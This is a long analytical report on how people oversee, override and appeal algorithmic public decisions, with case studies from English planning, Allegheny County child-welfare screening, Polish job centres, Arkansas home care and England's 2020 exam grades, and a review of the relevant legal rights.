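If a council refuses planning permission, the developer can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, where an inspector looks at the merits again and can grant permission. Developers can also appeal if the council takes too long to decide or attaches conditions they dislike.

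Neighbours who object to an approval have no such appeal. They can only ask the High Court for judicial review, normally within six weeks. As with the bus depot, the council could grant the same permission again even if the court ruled the first approval unlawful. Neighbours who lose may also have to pay part of the other side's legal costs.

Mondaq's *Fewer Committee Hold-ups*, citing Estates Gazette, reports that a third of refused applications are overturned on appeal. This probably means a third of appealed refusals, since many applicants never appeal. There is no figure for approvals that an inspector would have refused, because nobody can appeal an approval to an inspector. A council worried about its appeal record can improve it only by approving more applications.

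There are reasons for treating the two sides differently. A refusal stops owners from using their own land, and objectors can complain to the councillors they elect. Letting every unhappy neighbour appeal would also add delay to a system that ministers already consider too slow. But Ireland lets people who objected to an application appeal against its approval, so the English rule is not a necessity.

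The inspectors are independent, but they apply national policy. On 6 October 2026 planning minister Matthew Pennycook wrote to the head of the Inspectorate about the new rules. His letter, *The New National Planning Policy Framework* (Pennycook, 2026), describes a "universal tilt in favour of granting permission" for schemes inside settlements and for those outside that the policy supports in principle. He asked the Inspectorate to pass the letter to the inspectors who hear appeals. A council that refuses such a scheme now has to defend its decision before an inspector who starts from the same tilt.

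### Fewer decisions for councillors

Since 31 October 2026, national rules have also limited which applications elected councillors may decide. Before then, each council decided which applications to leave to its planning officers, who are employees. Many councils sent an application to a committee of councillors if it drew enough objections or if the local councillor asked.

Under the new system described in Lester Aldridge's *National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026), officers must decide most small applications, including house extensions and schemes of up to nine homes on less than half a hectare. Even 300 objections to eight houses would not send the decision to a committee. Officers normally decide larger schemes too. A larger scheme can go to a committee only if a nominated officer and a nominated councillor both agree that it raises a significant local issue or planning matter, so either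 can keep even a 600-home scheme from the committee by refusing.

This changes only a small share of decisions, because officers already made about 96 per cent of them, according to Mondaq's *The National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions*. But the other 4 per cent presumably included many of the applications that residents fought hardest. The government's reason is consistency, since a committee in one district might decide a scheme that an officer would decide in the next.

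The government consulted on the rules and received 611 responses. In Inside Housing's *Government delays planning committee reforms and promises review within two years*, the ministry acknowledges "strong opposition" from individuals who feared a loss of local democratic oversight. The ministry went ahead with the scheme but delayed its start by a month to give councils time to prepare. The regulations require a review by 31 October 2028. In *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact*, the Local Government Association, which represents councils, asked for the review to take place in 2027.

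Some councils tried to refuse the national delegation rules. *Bedford councillors vote to defend local voice over controversial planning applications* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Bedford's councillors backed a cross-party motion to protect residents' say. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Are You Ready For The National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026) says that several authorities voted against putting the rules into effect. Such votes have little legal force, because the national regulations prevail over a council's own constitution. If a committee decides a case it should have left to an officer, a court could also quash the decision, so a developer it refused might win without arguing the merits of the proposal.

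### Official AI tools

Extract, the best-known government AI tool for English planning, turns old planning maps and paper documents into digital data. The government announced it in June 2025 and built it with Google's Gemini model. An officer may need to correct a boundary it has drawn wrongly, but Extract does not recommend decisions, such as whether to approve a scheme.

Under the August 2026 rules, councils should use the online tools that the housing secretary publishes for preparing plans, and consider other planning software. The rules do not cover what a council should do if it disagrees with a tool's output. This hardly matters for maps and templates, but it would matter more if a later tool advised officers on applications, because under the delegation rules an officer would often be the only person who could reject the advice.

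The appeal rules would then make the tool's wrongful refusals much easier to find than its wrongful approvals. An applicant refused on the tool's bad advice could appeal to an inspector, but neighbours could challenge a wrongful approval only in court and only on points of law. If the tool's makers used appeal results to improve it, they would correct its wrongful refusals but almost none of its wrongful approvals, and each new version would probably approve more.

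## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: officials who can override a score

Since August 2016, child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have received a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports a worry about a child, a screener either sends an investigator to the family, which is known as screening the report in, or closes the report. Officials decide whether to override the score one family at a time.

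Officials can choose whether to investigate about four fifths of reports, those alleging things like neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. State law requires an investigation whenever someone alleges physical or sexual abuse, so the tool doesn't affect whether those reports are investigated.

### How a call becomes a score

The tool uses county records on everyone named in a report, including past child-welfare cases, benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version. One model estimated the chance that a child would be placed in care outside the home, and another the chance that someone would report the child again. The tool turned each probability into a number from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of cases. The screener saw the highest number that any child in the family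 received from either model.

If any child scored 18 or more for placement outside the home, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". The label was misleading, because the screener could still close the report with a supervisor's approval. Because one child's score was enough, larger families were more likely to reach the threshold. If each child had a 15 per cent chance of scoring 18 or more and siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39 per cent chance of reaching it. Siblings share many of the same records, so the real difference between larger and smaller families is smaller.

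The county later dropped the model that predicted repeat reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) sets out newer rules, under which some reports are screened in for investigation by default and others are screened out by default.

| Report | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, at least one child under 16 | A high-risk label, without the number | Investigate |
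| Score of 1 to 12, all children 7 or older | A low-risk label | Close |
| Any other score | The score | None |

Only a supervisor can override a default, and the department reports that supervisors do so regularly. The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. Investigators never see the score, so it can't influence what they conclude about the family.

The tool still appears to be in use. In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described staff using the score alongside their own experience. The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but more precisely, the model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal from home in that time. Removal often follows serious harm, but it is also a decision by the same system that uses the score.

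### The fault that produced wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. Its database queries sometimes returned zero for families who had a relevant record, so the calculation left out part of their history. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

The fault showed screeners wrong scores in real child-neglect cases, which would have been unethical to do deliberately as an experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore recalculate the scores and check whether staff had followed the wrong ones. They used records from January 2015 to December 2017, covering 19 months before the tool was introduced and 17 months with it. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, reports without a score and reports about families already under investigation,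 leaving 11,802 reports.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All, before and after the tool | About 45% |
| Correct score above the threshold, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score above the threshold, with the tool | 71% |
| Labelled mandatory on the screen | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The tool mainly changed which families the agency investigated. The overall investigation rate hardly changed, probably because the agency investigates as many families as it can.

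Staff rejected 34 per cent of the mandatory labels and 43 per cent of the mistaken ones, so they were clearly not just obeying the screen. They still investigated the other 57 per cent of families labelled by mistake, though they would presumably have investigated some of them without the label.

Even with the difference between 34 and 43 per cent, most overrides could have gone against correctly calculated scores. If 20 of every 100 labels were mistaken, staff would have rejected about 9 of the mistaken labels and 25 of the correct ones, so nearly three quarters of their overrides would have been of correct labels. Some of those overrides may have been right, since a family can have a high score and still not need an investigation.

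Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then opened cases for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the screeners' suspicions seem to have been well founded. When a score was too high, staff clearly corrected for it only at the top of the scale. Human judgement therefore gave the least protection to families whom the fault made look more dangerous than they were. Screeners may worry more about missing a child in danger than about sending an investigator unnecessarily.

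De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had advantages others might lack. They had heard the call, could look up the correct records in another system, and had learned the job before the score was introduced. After ten years with the tool, the county presumably employs screeners who have never worked without it.

The study also tests only one kind of mistake. The "correct" score came from the same model with the right data, so the results show that staff could often compensate for missing records, but not that they could recognise when the model itself was wrong about a family.

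### Later evidence on overrides and race

An earlier study by Chouldechova and colleagues, which the department cites in its 2024 paper, found that supervisors had overridden about a quarter of the mandatory labels. Whether the rate was a quarter or a third, supervisors did use their power to override. But in later interviews, also cited there, Kawakami and colleagues found that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They didn't know which data it used or how much each item counted, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out.

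Three evaluations compare the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates with and without a screening tool. A Stanford team commissioned by the county and a separate group led by Rittenhouse each studied Allegheny. The third was a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. The next table gives the results as reported in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

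| Evaluation | Reduction in the investigation gap | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford team, Allegheny | 32% | No |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny | 46% | Yes |
| Randomised trial, Larimer County | 50% | Yes |

These studies all point the same way, an agreement the department calls "striking", but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. *Better Together* (2025), a later paper on the Colorado trial, warns that its estimates are imprecise and that their size depends on the method of analysis. The Stanford team compared 2015–16 with October 2019 to March 2021, a period that included other policy changes and the start of the pandemic. Over that time, the share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20 per cent for reports the tool scored and by 18.4 per cent for abuse reports, where the tool was not used, so the tool can't explain most of the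 fall. Rittenhouse and colleagues handled this problem better by using changes among the unaffected reports as their comparison.

The evaluations compare workers who have a tool with workers who don't. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the workers' decisions with those the Allegheny tool would have produced alone, and finds that the tool's would have had a larger racial disparity. These findings can both be true if the score makes staff more consistent and staff reject some of its more unequal results. In that case, the county would lose something by abolishing either the tool or the override.

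### Polish clerks who rarely changed the result

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a program to sort unemployed people into three groups. It scored each person on 24 items, such as age, disability and length of unemployment. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, reports that around two thirds of people went into the second group, which got the most help, and about 30 per cent went into the third, which in theory could get some assistance but in practice got very little.

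A clerk could accept the computer's choice or change it. According to AlgorithmWatch, early statistics showed that clerks changed it in just under 1 per cent of cases. Later research found a higher rate, but still below 4 per cent.

Clerks had to give a reason only when they disagreed with the program. Most lacked the time to consider each decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. If a clerk saw 20 people a day and took ten minutes to justify each change, disagreeing with the program about a quarter of them would take 50 minutes a day.

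The low figure doesn't mean the clerks trusted the program. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. (GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives the 44 per cent as a share of staff.) Some clerks also changed the answers they entered until the program produced the group they wanted, and the statistics would count these cases as agreement.

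The Polish and American override rates measure different things, because Allegheny's third covers only reports near the top of the scale, while Poland's 1 per cent covers every classification, many of which were probably easy. Even so, the comparison suggests that working conditions matter more than the formal requirements for an override. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's permission to reject a mandatory label, which looks stricter than the Polish requirement to write down a reason. But a supervisor who gives permission shares the responsibility, whereas a Polish clerk had to worry about how a supervisor would react afterwards.

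The labour ministry had set the score boundaries so that about 60 per cent of people would land in the middle group, whatever their needs. Even a clerk with plenty of time could only have corrected individual results by moving people to another group, which would have left the boundaries unchanged.

Challenges from outsiders led to the system's end. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. The state's audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third group. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data the program could use. The government could perhaps have fixed this procedural fault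 with a new statute, but it chose to scrap the system by December 2019.

### Judges who disagree often

In many American courts, judges see a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. In *Man and Machine*, a review published in March 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely on these estimates too much. In the first randomised trial of such a tool in real courts, covering 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time. But they made about as many mistakes about who would reoffend as judges who didn't see the recommendations.

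The override rate alone doesn't show whether the judges rejected good advice or bad advice. The advice may have been bad, because one analysis found that the tool alone made more errors than judges did without it and would have imposed cash bail too readily.

Other studies in the review look at which recommendations judges reject. In Virginia, judges' departures from sentencing advice varied with the offender's age, employment, marital status and race, and Black offenders tended to get longer sentences as a result. A study of 62 judges setting bail found that some beat the algorithm while others did worse. Both groups considered facts that the algorithm ignored. The better judges were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which was useful information. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to how a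 defendant will behave.

A public body that wants to know whether overrides work needs to follow up the cases. This was possible in Allegheny for a while because a fault in the scoring tool produced wrong scores and researchers could recalculate the right ones. It is harder for courts because nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have offended if released.

### Cape Town's tribunal, with no algorithm involved

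People also agree with human advisers very often. Cape Town's Municipal Planning Tribunal rules on land use after reading a report by the city's planners. Kevin Bloom, a journalist at the South African news outlet Daily Maverick, examined the minutes of 1,328 rulings from July 2025 to July 2026 and found none that recorded an explicit departure from the planners' recommendation.

He also reports that rulings matched the recommendation in almost 90 per cent of cases. The two figures are consistent because the remaining 10 per cent weren't recorded as departures either.

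| What the minutes show | Rulings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 1,192 | 89.8% |
| Deferred, withdrawn or unclear | 136 | 10.2% |
| Explicit departure | 0 | 0% |

Some of the 136 may reflect a disagreement. The match rate was 96 per cent for administrative penalties but only 73 per cent for land-use applications, which call for more judgement. Sending an application back is sometimes a way to resist it without rejecting it. The deputy mayor, Eddie Andrews, said the tribunal occasionally reached a different conclusion, but gave no example.

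Andrews also argued that high agreement is to be expected when planners and tribunal members apply the same law and policy. This is a fair point about routine cases, but it's less convincing for the tribunal's July 2026 approval of two data centres near the airport. Objectors calculated that the centres would draw 174 megawatts of electricity and use about 4.4 billion litres of water a year. The tribunal approved the project by four votes to one and left water and power to a later plan. The dissenting member, Wally Johnstone, said that most of the panel didn't know how much water or power the project would need.

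The Cape Town example weakens the case that computers alone explain the Polish figures. Reviewers with many cases to decide will often accept a recommendation that is already written, whether a program or a planner produced it. The lack of recorded departures from the planners' advice also doesn't prove that the tribunal was wrong in any particular case. To find that out, someone would have to give a sample of the files to reviewers who hadn't seen the advice.

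### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Laws often allow a government to use an algorithm only if a person makes the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind, some of them about the Allegheny tool. He argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably supervise algorithms as the policies expect. Second, promising human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and software companies shift the blame to front-line staff.

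The Allegheny study is evidence against the strongest version of Green's first claim. Screeners noticed wrong scores and often acted on what they noticed. But they investigated more than half of the families labelled by mistake, even though they had the original records, the phone call and years of experience. An agency can't cite this result in support of its own system if its staff see only a score. Poland's clerks, who had little time and good reason to fear disagreeing, fit Green's account much better.

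Green's other claim is harder to test, though Allegheny gives it some support. The department stresses that screeners always keep their discretion, which answers the complaint that a machine decides which families to investigate. But a parent may object to the county using benefit or mental-health records to predict the removal of her child. Screeners' discretion doesn't address that objection, because they can close her case but can't take those records out of the model.

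Green doesn't want algorithms to make the decisions alone. He proposes that before an agency can use an algorithm, it should have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the task, with evidence that its staff can oversee it, and the public should have to review and approve that justification. Allegheny did part of this by consulting the community, commissioning an ethical review, paying for outside evaluations and publishing the results, while Poland's ministry kept its scoring rules secret until a court intervened. But the steps the county lists don't include a public decision on whether to have the tool.

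Before launching a tool, an agency could gather the kind of evidence Green wants by giving its staff old cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, and counting how many of the wrong scores they caught. This test wouldn't affect any family. Staff may behave differently when their decisions affect a real child, so the agency would still have to check a sample of overrides and acceptances after launch.

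### Article 14 and who may override

Green was writing about the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, in which the European Commission called human oversight "strictly necessary" for protecting fundamental rights. Article 14 of the final Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reject a result and stop the system.

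Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

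Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses some of Green's criticism by naming automation bias as a danger. A system like Poland's might still formally comply, since its clerks could reject any result. The article doesn't require an agency to show how often its staff catch mistakes, and it can't give them more time. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where in most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In Allegheny, a second person must instead agree before a screener can reject the high-risk default, which makes the computer's result harder to override.

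Allegheny's rules, like Article 14, give the person being scored no power to override the score. Stapleton and colleagues held seven discussion groups on scoring tools with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Participants wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use the tools, and some thought the money would do more good if it went to families. The department replied that these concerns did not appear justified and that participants hadn't seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to their fear of racism, but it can't settle how the county should spend its money or who should decide.

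In Poland, some clerks changed a result at the unemployed person's request, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that people could not appeal the classification. They could in theory refuse to be profiled, but Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that anyone who did so lost their unemployed status and, with it, their access to public healthcare.

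## Home-care hours in Arkansas and exam grades in England: appeals against computed decisions

Unlike unemployed people in Poland, disabled and elderly people in Arkansas could appeal when a formula cut their hours of home care. In England, schools could appeal against the exam grades that a statistical model gave their pupils in 2020. These appeals could correct mistakes in individual cases but could not change the formulas. Removing the Arkansas formula took lawsuits and pressure on the state legislature, and removing the English one took four days of protest.

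### From a nurse's judgement to 23 groups

ARChoices is part of Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. It pays carers to help disabled and elderly people in Arkansas with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. For about 17 years, a nurse from the state's Department of Human Services assessed each person and decided how many hours of help to give.

*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a ruling by the state's chief justice (Kemp, 2017), describes how Arkansas began using an algorithm to set home-care hours in January 2016. A nurse still visited and worked through a 286-question assessment. The algorithm used the answers to put the person in one of 23 groups, and the department had fixed weekly hours for each group, from 6 to 81. Nurses could not move anyone to a different group, so they had less power over the result than Allegheny County's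 call screeners have over a risk score.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* gives one reason for the change: the federal Medicaid agency had approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool to allocate hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports that the state also said the nurses' system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though recipients pointed to a lack of evidence for this. A formula does at least give the same hours to people with the same answers.

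By May 2016 the new system had cut hours for 47 per cent of recipients and raised them for 43 per cent. These figures don't establish whether the state saved money, because they don't show how large the changes were. Seven people who later sued had lost an average of 43 per cent of their hours.

| Plaintiff | Main conditions | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
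| Bradley Ledgerwood | Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Louella Jones | Cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Peggy Sanders | Heart, kidney and lung disease | 48 | 21 | 56% |
| Marcus Strope | Incomplete tetraplegia | 56 | About 32 | 43% |
| Winnie Winston | Severe spinal conditions | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Dana Wolf | Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Michael Yarra | Amputated leg, nerve damage | 42 | 33 | 21% |

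Jones testified that with 19 hours of home care a week, she went without food because she couldn't prepare meals, and had to stay in soiled clothing. She had no family or friends nearby and could not pay for more help.

### Why a hearing could not restore the hours

The department argued that the seven should have used its appeals process before going to court. The trial court found that an appeal would be futile and that the wait would do irreparable harm, and the state Supreme Court agreed. Kemp's ruling doesn't spell out why an appeal would be futile, but the system's design suggests the reason. A hearing could check whether the nurse had recorded Jones's answers correctly, but those answers determined her group, and the group determined her hours. Evidence that she was going hungry would presumably not have put her in another group, just as evidence about noise could not move the bus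 depot while quiet had a weight of only 0.2.

People also had trouble finding out what they were appealing against. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that a federal judge ruled the department had not given adequate notice of changes in how it set hours. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer for the recipients, says that a three-day federal trial improved the information everyone on the programme received. That made it easier to prepare an appeal, but the formula stayed the same.

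### How the Ledgerwood case removed the formula, and how it came back

The seven plaintiffs sued in state court in January 2017. They argued that the department had adopted the formula unlawfully, because state law requires an agency to give public notice of what a new rule will do. The department's notice had announced a new name for the programme and a higher pay rate for personal care but did not mention the formula. A letter to recipients had said, "You will continue to receive the same services." The formula did appear in the proposed rule, part of a 242-page packet.

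In February 2017 the trial court stopped the department from using the formula to reassess the seven plaintiffs or cut their hours, and the state Supreme Court upheld this order in November. On 14 May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The 2018 order gave thousands of people a protection that no individual appeal had offered.

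But Griffen had ruled on how the department adopted the formula, not on whether the formula was any good, so the department could adopt it again with better notice. It first passed an emergency rule, arguing that the judge's order had created an emergency by leaving it no way to assess people. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt. The department then took public comments, held five hearings around the state and adopted a permanent rule. On 8 October 2018, less than five months after banning the formula, Griffen allowed the department to use it again.

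The state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019 by five votes to two, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The majority said the emergency rule was exactly what Griffen's order had asked for. Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have got round the order by "running to the legislature".

The fallback outcome also helped the department. The recipients' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, argued that the department could simply let nurses decide again. But the federal Medicaid agency told the state that it would not approve a method based on professional discretion, according to an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. By October, almost 2,400 people were waiting for a decision on their applications, and more than 2,800 recipients were overdue for their annual assessment. The ban protected recipients from cuts, but it probably left some new applicants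 without any care.

### What replaced the formula

In December 2018 a panel of state legislators approved a different method, and the department began using it the next month. AFMC's *ARChoices In Home Care* (2019) describes an assessment carried out in a system called ARIA by a nurse working for Optum, a private contractor. Written Task and Hour Standards then set how many hours of help are reasonable for each daily task. Arkansas had replaced one standardised method with another rather than returning the decision to nurses.

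The new method soon produced its own disputes. De Liban (2019) reported in *ARChoices Update* that more than 85 people had called Legal Aid in nine months, most of them about to lose all their care. Legal Aid usually got them a new assessment, which qualified them for care. Appeals worked well here because a new assessment could correct a faulty one. But De Liban suspected that many more people had too few hours and were not appealing, perhaps because they didn't know they could. He also wrote that people on the programme wanted to form a group to have a say in decisions about it, with Bradley Ledgerwood as their contact.

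In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle another lawsuit, in which three disabled people said it had improperly reduced or ended services. It also promised changes to prevent improper cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

*Medicaid Home-Based Care* presents the fight over the original formula as a victory but omits the formula's return in October 2018. Schmude and colleagues distinguish judicial from non-judicial ways of contesting a decision, and the recipients needed both. The court removed the formula for less than five months, and the lawyer credits press coverage with the longer-term pressure that led legislators to replace it.

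### How England computed exam grades in 2020

England's government cancelled the summer exams of 2020 because of the pandemic. They included A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and which decide many university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools for the grade that each pupil would probably have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. In larger classes its model used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. It worked out how many of each grade a school should get:

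Share of pupils at a grade = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade in the subject. The model used pupils' earlier exam results to predict q, the share of this year's pupils who would get the grade, and p, the same share for the recent pupils. The share of this year's pupils whose earlier results were available is r. The model then assigned the grades in order of rank.

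Suppose a school has 20 pupils taking maths. None of its recent pupils got an A*, the top grade, and 10 per cent got an A. This year's pupils have slightly better earlier results, which raises the predicted share of As by 5 percentage points, and r is 0.8. The share of As is then 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 per cent, or about three pupils.

| Grade | Share in recent years | Predicted change (q − p) | Computed share | Pupils, rounded | Teachers' grades |
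|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| A | 10% | +5 | 14% | 3 | 5 |
| B | 30% | +5 | 34% | 7 | 7 |
| C | 40% | −5 | 36% | 7 | 5 |
| D | 20% | −5 | 16% | 3 | 1 |

In this invented school, the model lowers 12 of the 20 grades. The best pupil can't get an A*, however good she is, because nobody at her school has got one before. Even if she proved that her teachers had ranked her correctly, she would still get an A.

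Pupils learned their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, about 280,000, and raised 2.2 per cent. It did not change teachers' grades in very small classes, where past results were a poor guide. Private schools have more of these classes. The share of grades at private schools that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

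### An appeal that lasted less than a week

Ofqual's original rules allowed only schools to appeal, not pupils. A school could argue that someone had used the wrong data, or that its past results were a poor guide to current pupils' grades, for example because it had been a boys' school and had started admitting girls. These grounds gave an ordinary school little basis for appealing on behalf of one outstanding pupil.

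Two days before the results, just after Scotland abandoned its own computed grades, education secretary Gavin Williamson announced that pupils could also appeal to receive their mock exam grade if it was better than the computed one. This at least used evidence about the pupil instead of the school. But schools hold mocks at different times and mark them differently, some deliberately harshly, and some schools had not held any. On Saturday 15 August Ofqual published its criteria for a valid mock, then withdrew them the same evening.

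On Monday 17 August, four days after the computed grades came out, Ofqual and the government abandoned the model. Every pupil would get the teachers' grade, or the computed one if it was higher.

| A levels in England | Share of entries graded A or A* |
|---|---|
| 2019, exams | 25.2% |
| 2020, computed grades | 27.6% |
| 2020, after the switch | 38.1% |
| 2021, teachers' grades | 44.3% |
| 2023, exams | 26.5% |

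The switch to teachers' grades raised the number of top grades by more than a third. Ofqual had built the model to prevent such a rise, which showed that its concern about generous teachers was justified. More pupils now met the conditions of their university offers, so the government lifted its cap on student numbers, and popular courses had to find extra places or ask people to wait a year. Pupils with strict teachers did worse than equally good pupils with generous ones. People who had taken their exams in 2019 but applied late had to compete against the new grades.

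None of those disadvantages fell on the protesting pupils, since no grade went down. That made the refusal easier to accept than rejecting a site for a bus depot, which moves the noise to another neighbourhood. The refusal was still probably the best choice left by 17 August. Hundreds of thousands of individual appeals could not have been decided before the university term began, and even successful ones would have left the same rule in place for everyone else.

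### How few people appeal

Medicare Advantage plans, private health plans for older and disabled Americans, often require approval before they will pay for a treatment. In 2024 they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval, according to KFF, a health-policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those. KFF does not separate denials made by people from any that involved software.

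About 470,000 denials were appealed, and about 380,000 were reversed, which means that appeals overturned 9 per cent of all denials. The remaining 3.6 million stood because nobody challenged them. The share of mistakes among these may be lower than the four fifths reversed on appeal, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because a doctor sends missing paperwork. But if even a fifth of the unchallenged denials would have been reversed on appeal, that would be about 725,000 denials, nearly twice as many as were actually reversed.

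Appeals are even rarer in US insurance plans sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. KFF found that patients with these plans appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56 per cent of the denials they reviewed.

An agency that treats a low number of appeals as a sign of satisfaction could therefore be badly wrong. The number of reversals is also a poor guide if the agency corrects each case without fixing what caused the error. A health plan that reverses most appealed denials can still save money by denying too much, because so few patients appeal.

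### What the law lets people challenge

Four recent rules give people some right to question a computed decision. They differ in how much a human must have been involved, and in whether an organisation can act for everyone affected.

| Rule | Who may use it | Against what | Can a group use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | The person the decision concerns | A decision with legal or similarly serious effects, made solely by automated means | A non-profit body can act for people who ask it to, and some countries let it act unasked |
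| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | A person whose health, safety or basic rights a decision seems to harm | A decision based on the output of most kinds of listed high-risk system, even if an official made it | The right is individual, but an organisation can complain to the regulator under Article 85 |
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The person the decision concerns | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A non-profit body can act only for people who ask it to |
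| Memo M-25-21, from the White House budget office | A person whom a federal agency's decision affects | A harmful decision that relied mainly on "high-impact" AI | It sets up no group appeal, though agencies should seek public feedback |

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires them or a law authorises them. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The British act replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. It allows more automated decisions by default, but people keep the right to an explanation and human review, and stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

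Article 86 covers more decisions, but it entitles people only to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. It gives them no right to have the decision changed. It will probably be of little use before December 2027, when the postponed rules on listed high-risk systems take effect.

The American memo, issued in April 2025, directs federal agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. It replaced an earlier memo, M-24-10. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites that earlier memo as requiring public consultation and remedies for adverse decisions. Such memos don't bind state agencies like the one in Arkansas, and people ordinarily can't sue a federal agency for ignoring them.

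The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many systems that leave people little choice. Ofqual maintained that its model did not make automated decisions, because teachers had ranked the pupils and exam boards issued the grades. The British test of "meaningful" involvement would fit the Arkansas case better, since the nurse who asked the questions could not alter the result.

None of the four rules lets a person demand a different formula. The plaintiffs in Arkansas used a general public-notice law to stop the formula that set their home-care hours. Upturn's *Calculated Need Fact Sheet* advises lawyers dealing with similar Medicaid algorithms to learn how each state's version works and to bring collective challenges.

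### What people want from an appeal

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. They showed each person an invented letter in which their city said it had found, with the help of AI, that their home was an illegal holiday rental. The letter gave them six weeks to object by telephone. It was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but, as of January 2024, had not put into use.

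All 21 people first wanted to know why the city had picked them, and a list of the factors behind their score, such as "street code +3.87", didn't explain this. One man asked the city to name the rule he had broken and stop giving him numbers. Most cared about clearing up their own case. Some began to question the system only when they imagined that they had never rented out the home and couldn't prove it. Those who understood AI well and had worked on its fairness were the most likely to ask how the city had built the system.

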